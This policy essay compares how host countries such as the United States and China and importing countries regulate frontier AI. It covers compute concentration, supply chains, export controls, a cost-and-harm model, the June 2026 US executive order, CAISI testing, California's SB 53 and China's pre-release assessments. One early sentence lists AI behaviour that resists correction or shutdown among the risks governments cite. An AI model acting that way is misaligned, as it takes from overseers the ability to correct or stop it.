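# Regulating frontier AI in the countries that build it and the countries that import it

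## Which countries build frontier AI and which import it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means one model can do many kinds of task, from translating a contract to searching a computer network for weaknesses, and other companies can build it into their own products. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok are American examples. Their nearest Chinese rivals include Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training programme. Few companies can afford that, and almost everyone else in the world uses the models those few companies make.

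Governments want rules for these models because every product built on a model inherits its risks. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, name help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. The developer largely determines these risks while training the model. A government can question a developer in its own country before the model exists, while other governments first encounter the model as a finished foreign product.

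A host country is one where a frontier developer has its headquarters, which in practice means the United States or China. An importing country mainly uses frontier models from elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the same line between "producer" and "dependent" states, and add that some dependent states are more dependent than others. A middle power is an importer with bargaining power from its market, its place in the supply chain or its regional influence.

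Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, by outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. They took the threshold from SB 53, a 2025 California law. The test is attractive because anyone can apply it using published estimates, but it measures training compute rather than capability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A developer in Paris or Seoul could therefore, in principle, stay below the threshold and still match a model that had crossed it a year earlier, so it is safer to define the frontier by capability.

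### Compute, models and money

The most quoted figure on concentration is that 90% of the compute for frontier AI, meaning the computing power that trains and runs the models, is in the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports this figure. It comes from June 2025 Epoch AI data on large clusters of AI chips, which covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

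Epoch AI, a research group, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI compute ends up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are less powerful on average, partly because of US export controls.

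Those shares measure where the chips are located, not who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Top-ranked models are even more concentrated in the two host countries. Woodward and Rogoyski, working from the index's first edition, report that all fifty come from these two countries; CNAS's August 2026 update gives the share as "virtually all". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a broader set of "notable" models, hand-picked for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or many citations. For 2025 it lists 50 American models, 30 Chinese and five South Korean, with one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United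 Kingdom. A notable model is not necessarily a frontier model, so South Korea's five do not make it a host country. Many more countries can train a model than can train one that competes with the best. Stanford HAI's looser count of all documented releases up to 2025 includes 1,618 models from the United States, 849 from China, 229 from Britain, 141 from France and 125 from Canada.

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, of which $285.9 billion (83%) went to American companies. China came second with $12.4 billion and Britain third with $5.9 billion. Stanford HAI warns that this comparison understates China, whose state-run investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. China is a host country because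 of its models, but its compute and revenue are much closer to those of a large importer than to those of the United States.

### From chips to applications

A frontier model comes near the end of a supply chain, and the countries that matter change from layer to layer.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute but does not make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes virtually every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for the lithography machines that print the circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory that the chips need. Japanese firms supply chipmaking equipment and materials.

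The chips then go into data centres. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. This count is a poor measure of AI capacity, since it ranks Germany above China and gives every building equal weight. Even AI data centres vary greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

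The models sit above the data centres, and applications such as a hospital's triage tool or a bank's fraud checks sit above the models. An organisation that puts a model built by someone else to such a use is called a deployer. Stanford HAI finds the application layer less concentrated than models or compute, with room for countries to specialise, such as Germany in manufacturing, Estonia in education and South Africa in finance. It also treats data and skilled people as separate layers.

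A country that controls one layer of this chain does not necessarily control the next. National control over some part of the chain is usually called "sovereign AI". Abu Dhabi's government has a sovereign AI cloud that keeps the machines and sensitive government data in the emirate, but Oracle runs the service and the more than 4,000 processors come from Nvidia. Such dependence is typical. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

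### Countries that fit neither group

France and Canada each have a notable AI developer, Mistral AI and Cohere respectively. Schwab and colleagues treat both countries as boundary cases because the two companies train and release general-purpose models but fall below the 10²⁶ line on estimated compute. Mistral's models also have a modest export market. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds Mistral tied with Google's Gemma as the second most common foundation for other countries' national models, after Meta's Llama. France and Canada therefore each have a developer to regulate, though neither company leads the field. South Korea is moving toward the same position. A consortium under SK Telecom has trained a model with 519 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and CNAS judges that all the national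 models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier.

Britain hosts a frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, which does much of its work in London under British law but has an American parent company. Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The British government can therefore assess a foreign model's capabilities itself, which is unusual for an importer, but testing a model gives it no power over the company that made it.

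The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan import frontier models but export goods that are essential for training them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the states that produce these models rely on advanced lithography and Taiwanese fabrication. This dependence may give the exporters some leverage in negotiations, but it does not give them authority over model developers. The Dutch government, for example, can refuse an export licence for an ASML machine, but it cannot order OpenAI to run a safety test.

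The Gulf states import frontier AI for now, but they have invested heavily in data centres. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has a framework with Washington for a campus that would draw five gigawatts of power. For the campus, Abu Dhabi accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. HUMAIN, a Saudi state company, is aiming for 2,200 megawatts. CNAS finds that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment. That total adds announced plans to money already spent and, according to CNAS's method note, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), excludes American and Chinese projects.

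### Three ways a model crosses a border

Which governments can cut off a model depends on how it arrives.

Countries most commonly import frontier AI through hosted access. The model stays on the provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet, either through a website or through a programming interface that their own software can call. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 45 were available through such an interface. Both the user's government and the government of the developer's home country can block the service or forbid its sale. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. International customers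 regained access to the more widely used of the two on 1 July.

A customer can also reach the same model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the largest clouds all offer models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic alongside open-weight ones. The customer's contract is with the cloud company, and the data centre may well be in the customer's own country. In June, this arrangement did not protect customers from a foreign government's decision. Woodward and Rogoyski report that cloud customers lost the models at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty lay on the model's supplier.

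If anything, providing a model through the cloud increases the number of governments that can block access to it. For example, a German hospital might use an American model hosted in an American cloud company's Frankfurt data centre. The US government can give orders to both the developer and the cloud company. The German government can order the data centre to stop serving the model, but has no ready way to make the developer keep providing it. Local servers help keep patient data in Germany, but they don't guarantee continued access to the model.

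An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run on their own computers. Once a copy is on a machine in Nairobi or Oslo, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off, and only the local government can forbid its use. Beijing could still stop its companies from releasing later versions, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise importing countries to keep lawful copies of the weights, and the machines to run them, instead of relying on download sites to stay open. But a model the size of Kimi K3 needs many advanced chips, so importers would still depend on the chip supply chain.

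### Three legal footholds

A government that wants to tell a developer how to behave, and not only cut off access, needs some legal authority over the company. There are three ways to get it.

Territory gives a state its most direct hold over AI companies. A state can regulate what happens inside its borders, so it can inspect an office, question staff, and license or close a data centre. If a company trains its models there, the government can step in before release. But this hold covers only what is physically in the country. The United Arab Emirates can set rules for data centres in Abu Dhabi but not for researchers in San Francisco.

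A company's nationality depends on where it is headquartered or registered, and that state can give it orders wherever it does business. This is how a letter from Washington to one American company could stop work in offices across Europe. A company's nationality can also change when it is bought. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory and its staff stayed in London, but control passed to a parent company subject to American law. The United States also attaches conditions to American technology itself, so Nvidia chips in the Gulf remain subject to American rules.

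A state can still regulate through its market, by setting conditions for selling a product to its residents or penalising harmful effects that they suffer, even when the seller has no office there. For most importing countries this is the only leverage they have over a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues describe these states as governing models from companies they "cannot license or tax", which is a little too strong, since a country can tax local sales and require a permit for a service. But it cannot license the training, and its leverage depends on how much the developer wants to sell there. That leverage is weakest with open weights, where there may be no sale and no seller within reach.

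The table shows what each kind of country has. The Netherlands and France share their market foothold with the rest of the European Union, so it is much larger than either country would have alone.

| Country | Territory | Company's nationality | Sales or effects in its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China | Frontier developers' offices, staff and data centres | Yes, over their own frontier developers | Yes, over each other's developers where these sell |
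| France, Canada | Offices and staff of Mistral AI or Cohere | Only over developers below the frontier | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's London laboratory | Over the British subsidiary, not its American parent | Yes |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Chip-industry plants | Over chip-industry suppliers, not frontier developers | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Large data centres | Over local operators, not frontier developers | Yes, but the markets are small |
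| Most other importing countries | At most a foreign company's local office or servers | No | Yes, in proportion to the size of the market |

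## Why host and importing countries want different rules

Governments answer mainly to their own people. When the US government decides how much safety work to require of OpenAI, it has good reason to count American costs and benefits in full and foreign ones only in part. Importing countries face a different mix of costs and benefits, so they would often choose different rules.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

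Developers' revenue goes first to the host country. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to its stock-market filing (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to its listing documents (Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026).

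Little of this is taxable profit yet. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, with $18.8 billion spent on compute and infrastructure. For now the United States probably gains more from jobs, share prices and chip orders than from taxing Anthropic's profits. A few importing countries share in the gains as owners, since Anthropic's investors include Singapore's GIC and Temasek and the Qatar Investment Authority. Most countries have no such funds.

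The host can also use a new model first. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy writer Leicht notes that the first organisations Anthropic allowed to use Mythos, in April 2026, were all in the United States. By late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. A lead like that matters most in cyberattack and defence, where a model has to beat whatever the other side is using. It matters less for tasks such as translation, where last year's software can be good enough.

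The harms from frontier AI can reach more countries than the revenue does. A criminal in one country can use an American model to attack a hospital in another, even if the hospital has never bought any AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that states with strong rules remain exposed to failures and misuse that begin in states with weak ones. There may also not be enough money to compensate the victims. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic has told investors the losses from an AI catastrophe could be too large for any one insurance company.

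Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when they fall on third parties, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A host government can correct this to protect its own residents, but it has much less reason to protect people abroad.

It's harder to predict who will lose jobs. In *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World*, Leicht expects displacement to come earlier and hit harder outside the United States. Leicht thinks American workers will adopt AI sooner, which makes them harder to replace with autonomous agents, and that most new AI-based businesses will start in the United States. But in *Permanent Periphery*, Leicht allows that the American and Chinese labour markets might be hit harder in the short term.

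### Disruption without the tax revenue

More worryingly, Leicht claims that importing countries will have to support displaced workers without being able to tax the companies that displaced them. Some of the money that paid those workers will go abroad, and some of what stays will become profits, which most rich countries tax more lightly than wages.

An example with invented figures shows both effects. A Spanish insurer spends €50,000 a year to employ a clerk, and the state collects €20,000 of it in income tax and social contributions. The insurer replaces the clerk with a €15,000 AI service from an American developer and keeps the other €35,000 as profit. At a corporate tax rate of 25%, Spain collects €8,750, less than half of what it collected before, and it may also owe the clerk unemployment benefit. The United States can tax most of any profit the developer makes on the €15,000. If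 competition forces the insurer to cut its prices, Spain collects even less corporate tax.

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, simulated these effects for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Across six scenarios, ten-year tax revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower. After modest spending on displaced workers, the net loss reached 28% in the worst case. They stress that these figures are not predictions. The shift from wages to profits would also reduce US tax revenue, so only the loss from profits moving abroad is specific to importers.

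Importing countries can still put a sales tax on AI services, though local buyers would probably pay much of it. Taxing the developer itself is harder because international tax rules leave states little room, as Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) points out. Governments also struggle to define what they would be taxing. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes an economist who asks what counts as one robot, or one "token", the small unit of text in which developers measure use.

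Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the minimum tax on the most profitable companies in all countries at once. This would require global coordination, presumably including the countries that now collect the most tax. Anthropic and OpenAI have both suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI, but if only the US adopted them, the revenue would go to the US Treasury.

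### A simple cost-and-harm model

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how a host government can make a sensible decision for itself and a poor one for the world. Suppose a precaution, such as two more months of testing before release, costs C and prevents expected harm H (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). The host bears a share s of that harm and other countries bear the rest. A host that pays the whole cost and looks only to its own interest will require the precaution only if

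s × H > C

A precaution benefits the world whenever the harm it prevents, H, is greater than its cost, C. If C = 10, H = 30 and the host's share of the harm, s, is 0.2, the host would pay 10 to avoid 6 of harm, a loss of 4, so it doesn't require the precaution. Other countries would have avoided 24 of harm for free, and the world would have gained 20. With these values of H and s, the host requires any precaution that costs less than 6 and rejects those that cost between 6 and 30, though the world would benefit from them too.

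The result changes if developers raise their prices and foreign buyers pay half the cost. The host then pays 5 to avoid 6, so it gains 1 and acts. Foreign countries pay 5 to avoid 24 and are still far better off. In general, if foreigners pay a share p of the cost, the host acts when s × H > (1 − p) × C. If an importer complains about the price of American models, that price may be what makes American safety rules politically possible.

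Hosts can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a host cuts off all foreign users of a model because some of them might use it to attack the host. This spares the host 10 of harm and costs its firms 2 in lost sales, but foreign users lose 25. The host gains 8, but the world as a whole loses 17. Economists call such measures "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) takes its definition from Joan Robinson, who in 1937 used the term for policies "designed to benefit one nation at the expense of the rest". The US government faced a choice of this kind in June 2026, though its order ended up cutting off Americans as well.

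| Illustrative case | Host | Other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution, host pays the whole cost | −4 (so it does not act) | +24 | +20 |
| Precaution, foreign buyers pay half | +1 (so it acts) | +19 | +20 |
| Host cuts off foreign users | +8 (so it acts) | −25 | −17 |

Importers therefore have reason to want stricter rules than the host does on how developers build and test models, and looser rules on who may use them. A cut-off would still leave the world better off if it also kept the model from criminals who would have done more than 17 of harm in other countries.

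### Objections to the model

The host's share of the harm may be higher than 0.2, since Americans are heavy users of American models. With C = 10 and H = 30, the host acts once its share exceeds one third. Even a very selfish host would also have reason to prevent a catastrophe. If H is 1,000, a host that bears only 5% of the harm still avoids a loss of 50 at a cost of 10. On this view, the United States and China should need no foreign encouragement to prevent the worst outcomes.

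But that holds only if their governments believe the danger is real and can accept a delay. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that countries may face a trade-off between safety measures and domestic progress, particularly when they think others are not taking comparable measures. If the US government believes that a two-month delay would give China an advantage worth 60, the host's loss from the precaution rises from 10 to 70, and the host again does not take it.

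Importing countries' demands can also conflict with the world's interest, because a country that pays nothing for a precaution will favour it however much it costs others. If the testing cost 50 and still prevented only 30 of harm, importers would gain 24 and ask for it, although the world as a whole would lose 20. Importers also have an incentive to do too little themselves, since they benefit from a host's caution whether or not they contribute.

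Economists call this free-riding, and it is common with public goods, which people can enjoy without paying for them. A philosopher writing for Gizmodo applied the idea to AI research, where everyone might gain from restraint but each participant does better by carrying on. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how far the idea fits AI safety, drawing on lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. In the first example above, importers stand to gain 24 and could easily compensate the host for its loss of 4. But there are more than 190 importers, and each would rather the others paid.

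Foreign sales give hosts some reason to treat importers well. If customers lose trust and leave for good, so that cutting off foreigners costs the host's firms 12 instead of 2, the host loses 2 overall and has no reason to do it. How much this matters to a government depends on what it wants from AI. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* contrasts a military view, in which a host keeps its best models from others, with an economic one, in which it sells as many as it can. Between the two, a host can sell access in return for loyalty. However, the need to keep customers' trust protects access more than it protects safety. Customers will leave a supplier that might cut them off, but they have less reason to leave one whose model helps a criminal attack someone else.

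The arithmetic also assumes that a government pursues its country's interest. But an industry can steer regulation to its own advantage, which is called regulatory capture. A captured host government might refuse even the precautions that cost less than 6. Stricter rules may not solve this, since AI safety regulation also carries a big risk of capture, according to the R Street Institute. For example, a large developer might welcome paperwork that a smaller rival can't afford.

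Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies can respond by leaving the market. When many governments are involved, companies can play one off against another. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, and that Mistral partly did the same in the EU, so regulators in importing countries can be captured too. They expect governments to keep separate rules where it matters most to them and cooperate only selectively.

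Investment can move as well. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that an AI tax would send investment elsewhere, and says firms facing resistance to data centres in the United States are already looking to Brazil and Mexico. Such investment gives those countries a share of the gains, but the risk of losing it makes any government more cautious about being the first to impose a cost.

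The open hostility between Washington and Anthropic is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use. Anthropic evidently could not control its host government. This is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, since Anthropic's competitors may have taken over that work.

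### The power of deployer states

So far importers have mostly waited for a host to decide. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, think importers can do more. They divide the world into "developer states", of which there may be only two to four, and "deployer states", whose companies adapt and use models built elsewhere. Countries whose companies modify models heavily fall in a grey zone between the two. A small deployer state can write rules for a developer in California, but it usually can't enforce them because the people responsible and their assets are out of its reach. It can enforce rules on the local bank or hospital that uses the model.

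Their sequel, *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, gives several reasons why this should work better than regulating big technology platforms has. Building an application on top of a model costs far less than building the model, so there should be many deployers and no dominant one. That makes them less able to outspend the regulator or hire away its staff. Firms that comply will want their competitors to comply too, and may sue those that don't. Deployers also want safer models and someone to share the liability with, which makes them allies of a government that wants more from developers. The argument depends on a competitive market for applications, so it weakens if developers start selling finished legal or medical services themselves.

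Leicht is much more pessimistic. A country that slows the use of AI to save jobs may make its whole economy less competitive, and the US government has threatened to use trade and military support against countries that regulate its developers heavily. The two arguments are partly about different rules, since Leicht's applies best to rules that keep AI out, such as requiring a human in every process. Requiring a Kenyan bank to check an AI system's lending decisions for errors costs much less and gives the US government little reason to object.

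Rules for deployers also have a more basic limit because deployers cannot fix every risk, as Hacker and colleagues accept. Kenya's rule would do nothing about a criminal abroad who uses the same model to break into the bank. Such rules may even make models less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a formal model of a regulator, a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its product. In this model, weak rules that apply only to the specialists can lower overall safety, since the developer can leave more of the safety work to them. Adequate standards for both work better than standards for either alone. An importing country can set standards for the specialists by itself, but it needs some influence over developers to hold them to standards too.

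Hacker and colleagues would seek that influence through international technical standards. Standards bodies usually give each national member one vote, so a small country has more say there than it would by trying to enforce its own law on foreign companies. The EU's AI Act gives such standards legal weight, because a company that follows the recognised ones is presumed to comply with the Act. Even so, Hacker and colleagues expect a hierarchy among countries to persist, and few coalitions of importers could offer developers a market as valuable as the EU's.

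## How host governments oversee their own developers

The United States and China have used their direct authority over frontier developers very differently. A Chinese company has to pass a government assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. The US federal government had no comparable law in late 2026. It relied on a voluntary review whose rules it kept private, and the most detailed US requirements came from California.

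### The June 2026 executive order

Federal testing began with a few voluntary agreements. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month earlier Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the White House had begun planning a more formal arrangement.

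President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, consults other officials and decides based on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

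Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to the other trusted partners, although press reports usually describe the period as a wait before public release. Ordinary customers could therefore wait longer. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone grow a pathogen might not qualify.

Developers face no penalty under the order for refusing to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It leaves intact any powers that agencies already have under other laws, so it does not ban licensing.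 Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### CAISI's tests

CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests models, is the part of this system that most resembles a safety regulator, but it cannot approve or refuse a release. No law sets out its duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The executive order gives NIST only a consulting role and leaves the NSA to decide which models are covered.

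The centre is also small and unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted days and the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

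US oversight has become much harder to judge from outside because CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports while the administration implemented the June order. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and they had not resumed by November.

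### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review with developers. On 4 August the White House went over the result with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models. During the review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees can use it, and log who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version.

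The government has classified the benchmark and the threshold, and that secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something too. This argument does not cover the framework itself, which is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that this did not oblige the White House to share it with everyone. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release it "baffling".

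Keeping the review framework secret favours the companies that took part in the discussions about it. Other developers can't tell whether their next model will need a review, or how to prepare for one. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished in mid-October.

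### Trusted partners and the licensing dispute

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the voluntary system worked before the framework was ready. In late June, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, gave the government the names of its partners, and released the model to them first. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and described them as government-approved. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release.

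Later in July, CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the companies on the existing lists for Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos, and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays the report, which relies on two unnamed sources. Approval would run through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. The government has published neither a list of partners nor the criteria for choosing them.

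The White House denies that it approves releases. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios after a second *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light". The official said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that testing and meetings are voluntary. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary, but said it did not want the arrangement to become permanent.

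Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only and argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner also worries about favouritism, giving the hypothetical example of officials granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart. Conner accepts, however, that another administration might have had good reason to restrict Mythos. An unnamed AI executive quoted by Politico called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

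The two sides can both be partly right. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. The critics' evidence is strongest for June and July. Conner gives no example of a company that suffered for refusing a review under the finished framework, but such a case might be hard to find because so much of the system is secret.

The current arrangement may be less predictable for developers than the licensing that the White House says it has avoided. A proper licensing system would at least give developers published criteria and a way to appeal, while the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

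### California's SB 53 and the fight over state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

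Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

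SB 53 requires all covered developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

California's law works mainly by making companies keep their own promises. The state can penalise a developer that ignores its published framework or makes false statements about risk, but it cannot reject the framework as too weak or stop a release. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

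New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Trump administration wants Congress to preempt, or override, state laws of this kind. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that made some federal broadband funding conditional on states not enforcing AI laws that the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development and to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models illegally, according to Reason (2026). A bipartisan discussion draft in June would have temporarily preempted certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

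None of these steps suspends SB 53. An executive order can put pressure on a state, but only Congress or a court can override its law. Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty different rulebooks. However, federal law contained no equivalent of SB 53's publication duties, so preemption without a replacement would leave Americans and foreign governments with less public information about frontier models.

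### China's rules for releasing a model

China's main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file details with the CAC before it launches any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes general-purpose chatbots.

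The company applies through the CAC's provincial office. It hands over its own assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The authorities can test the model themselves before they accept the filing. A company that builds an application on an approved model usually needs only a simpler registration.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets numerical targets. A developer needs at least 2,000 questions for testing its model's answers, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model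 avoid politics altogether. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The content duties continue after launch. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. They must stop and report illegal content, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated material. The authorities can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. The CAC publishes the names of approved services, but not the companies' assessments, test questions or keyword lists.

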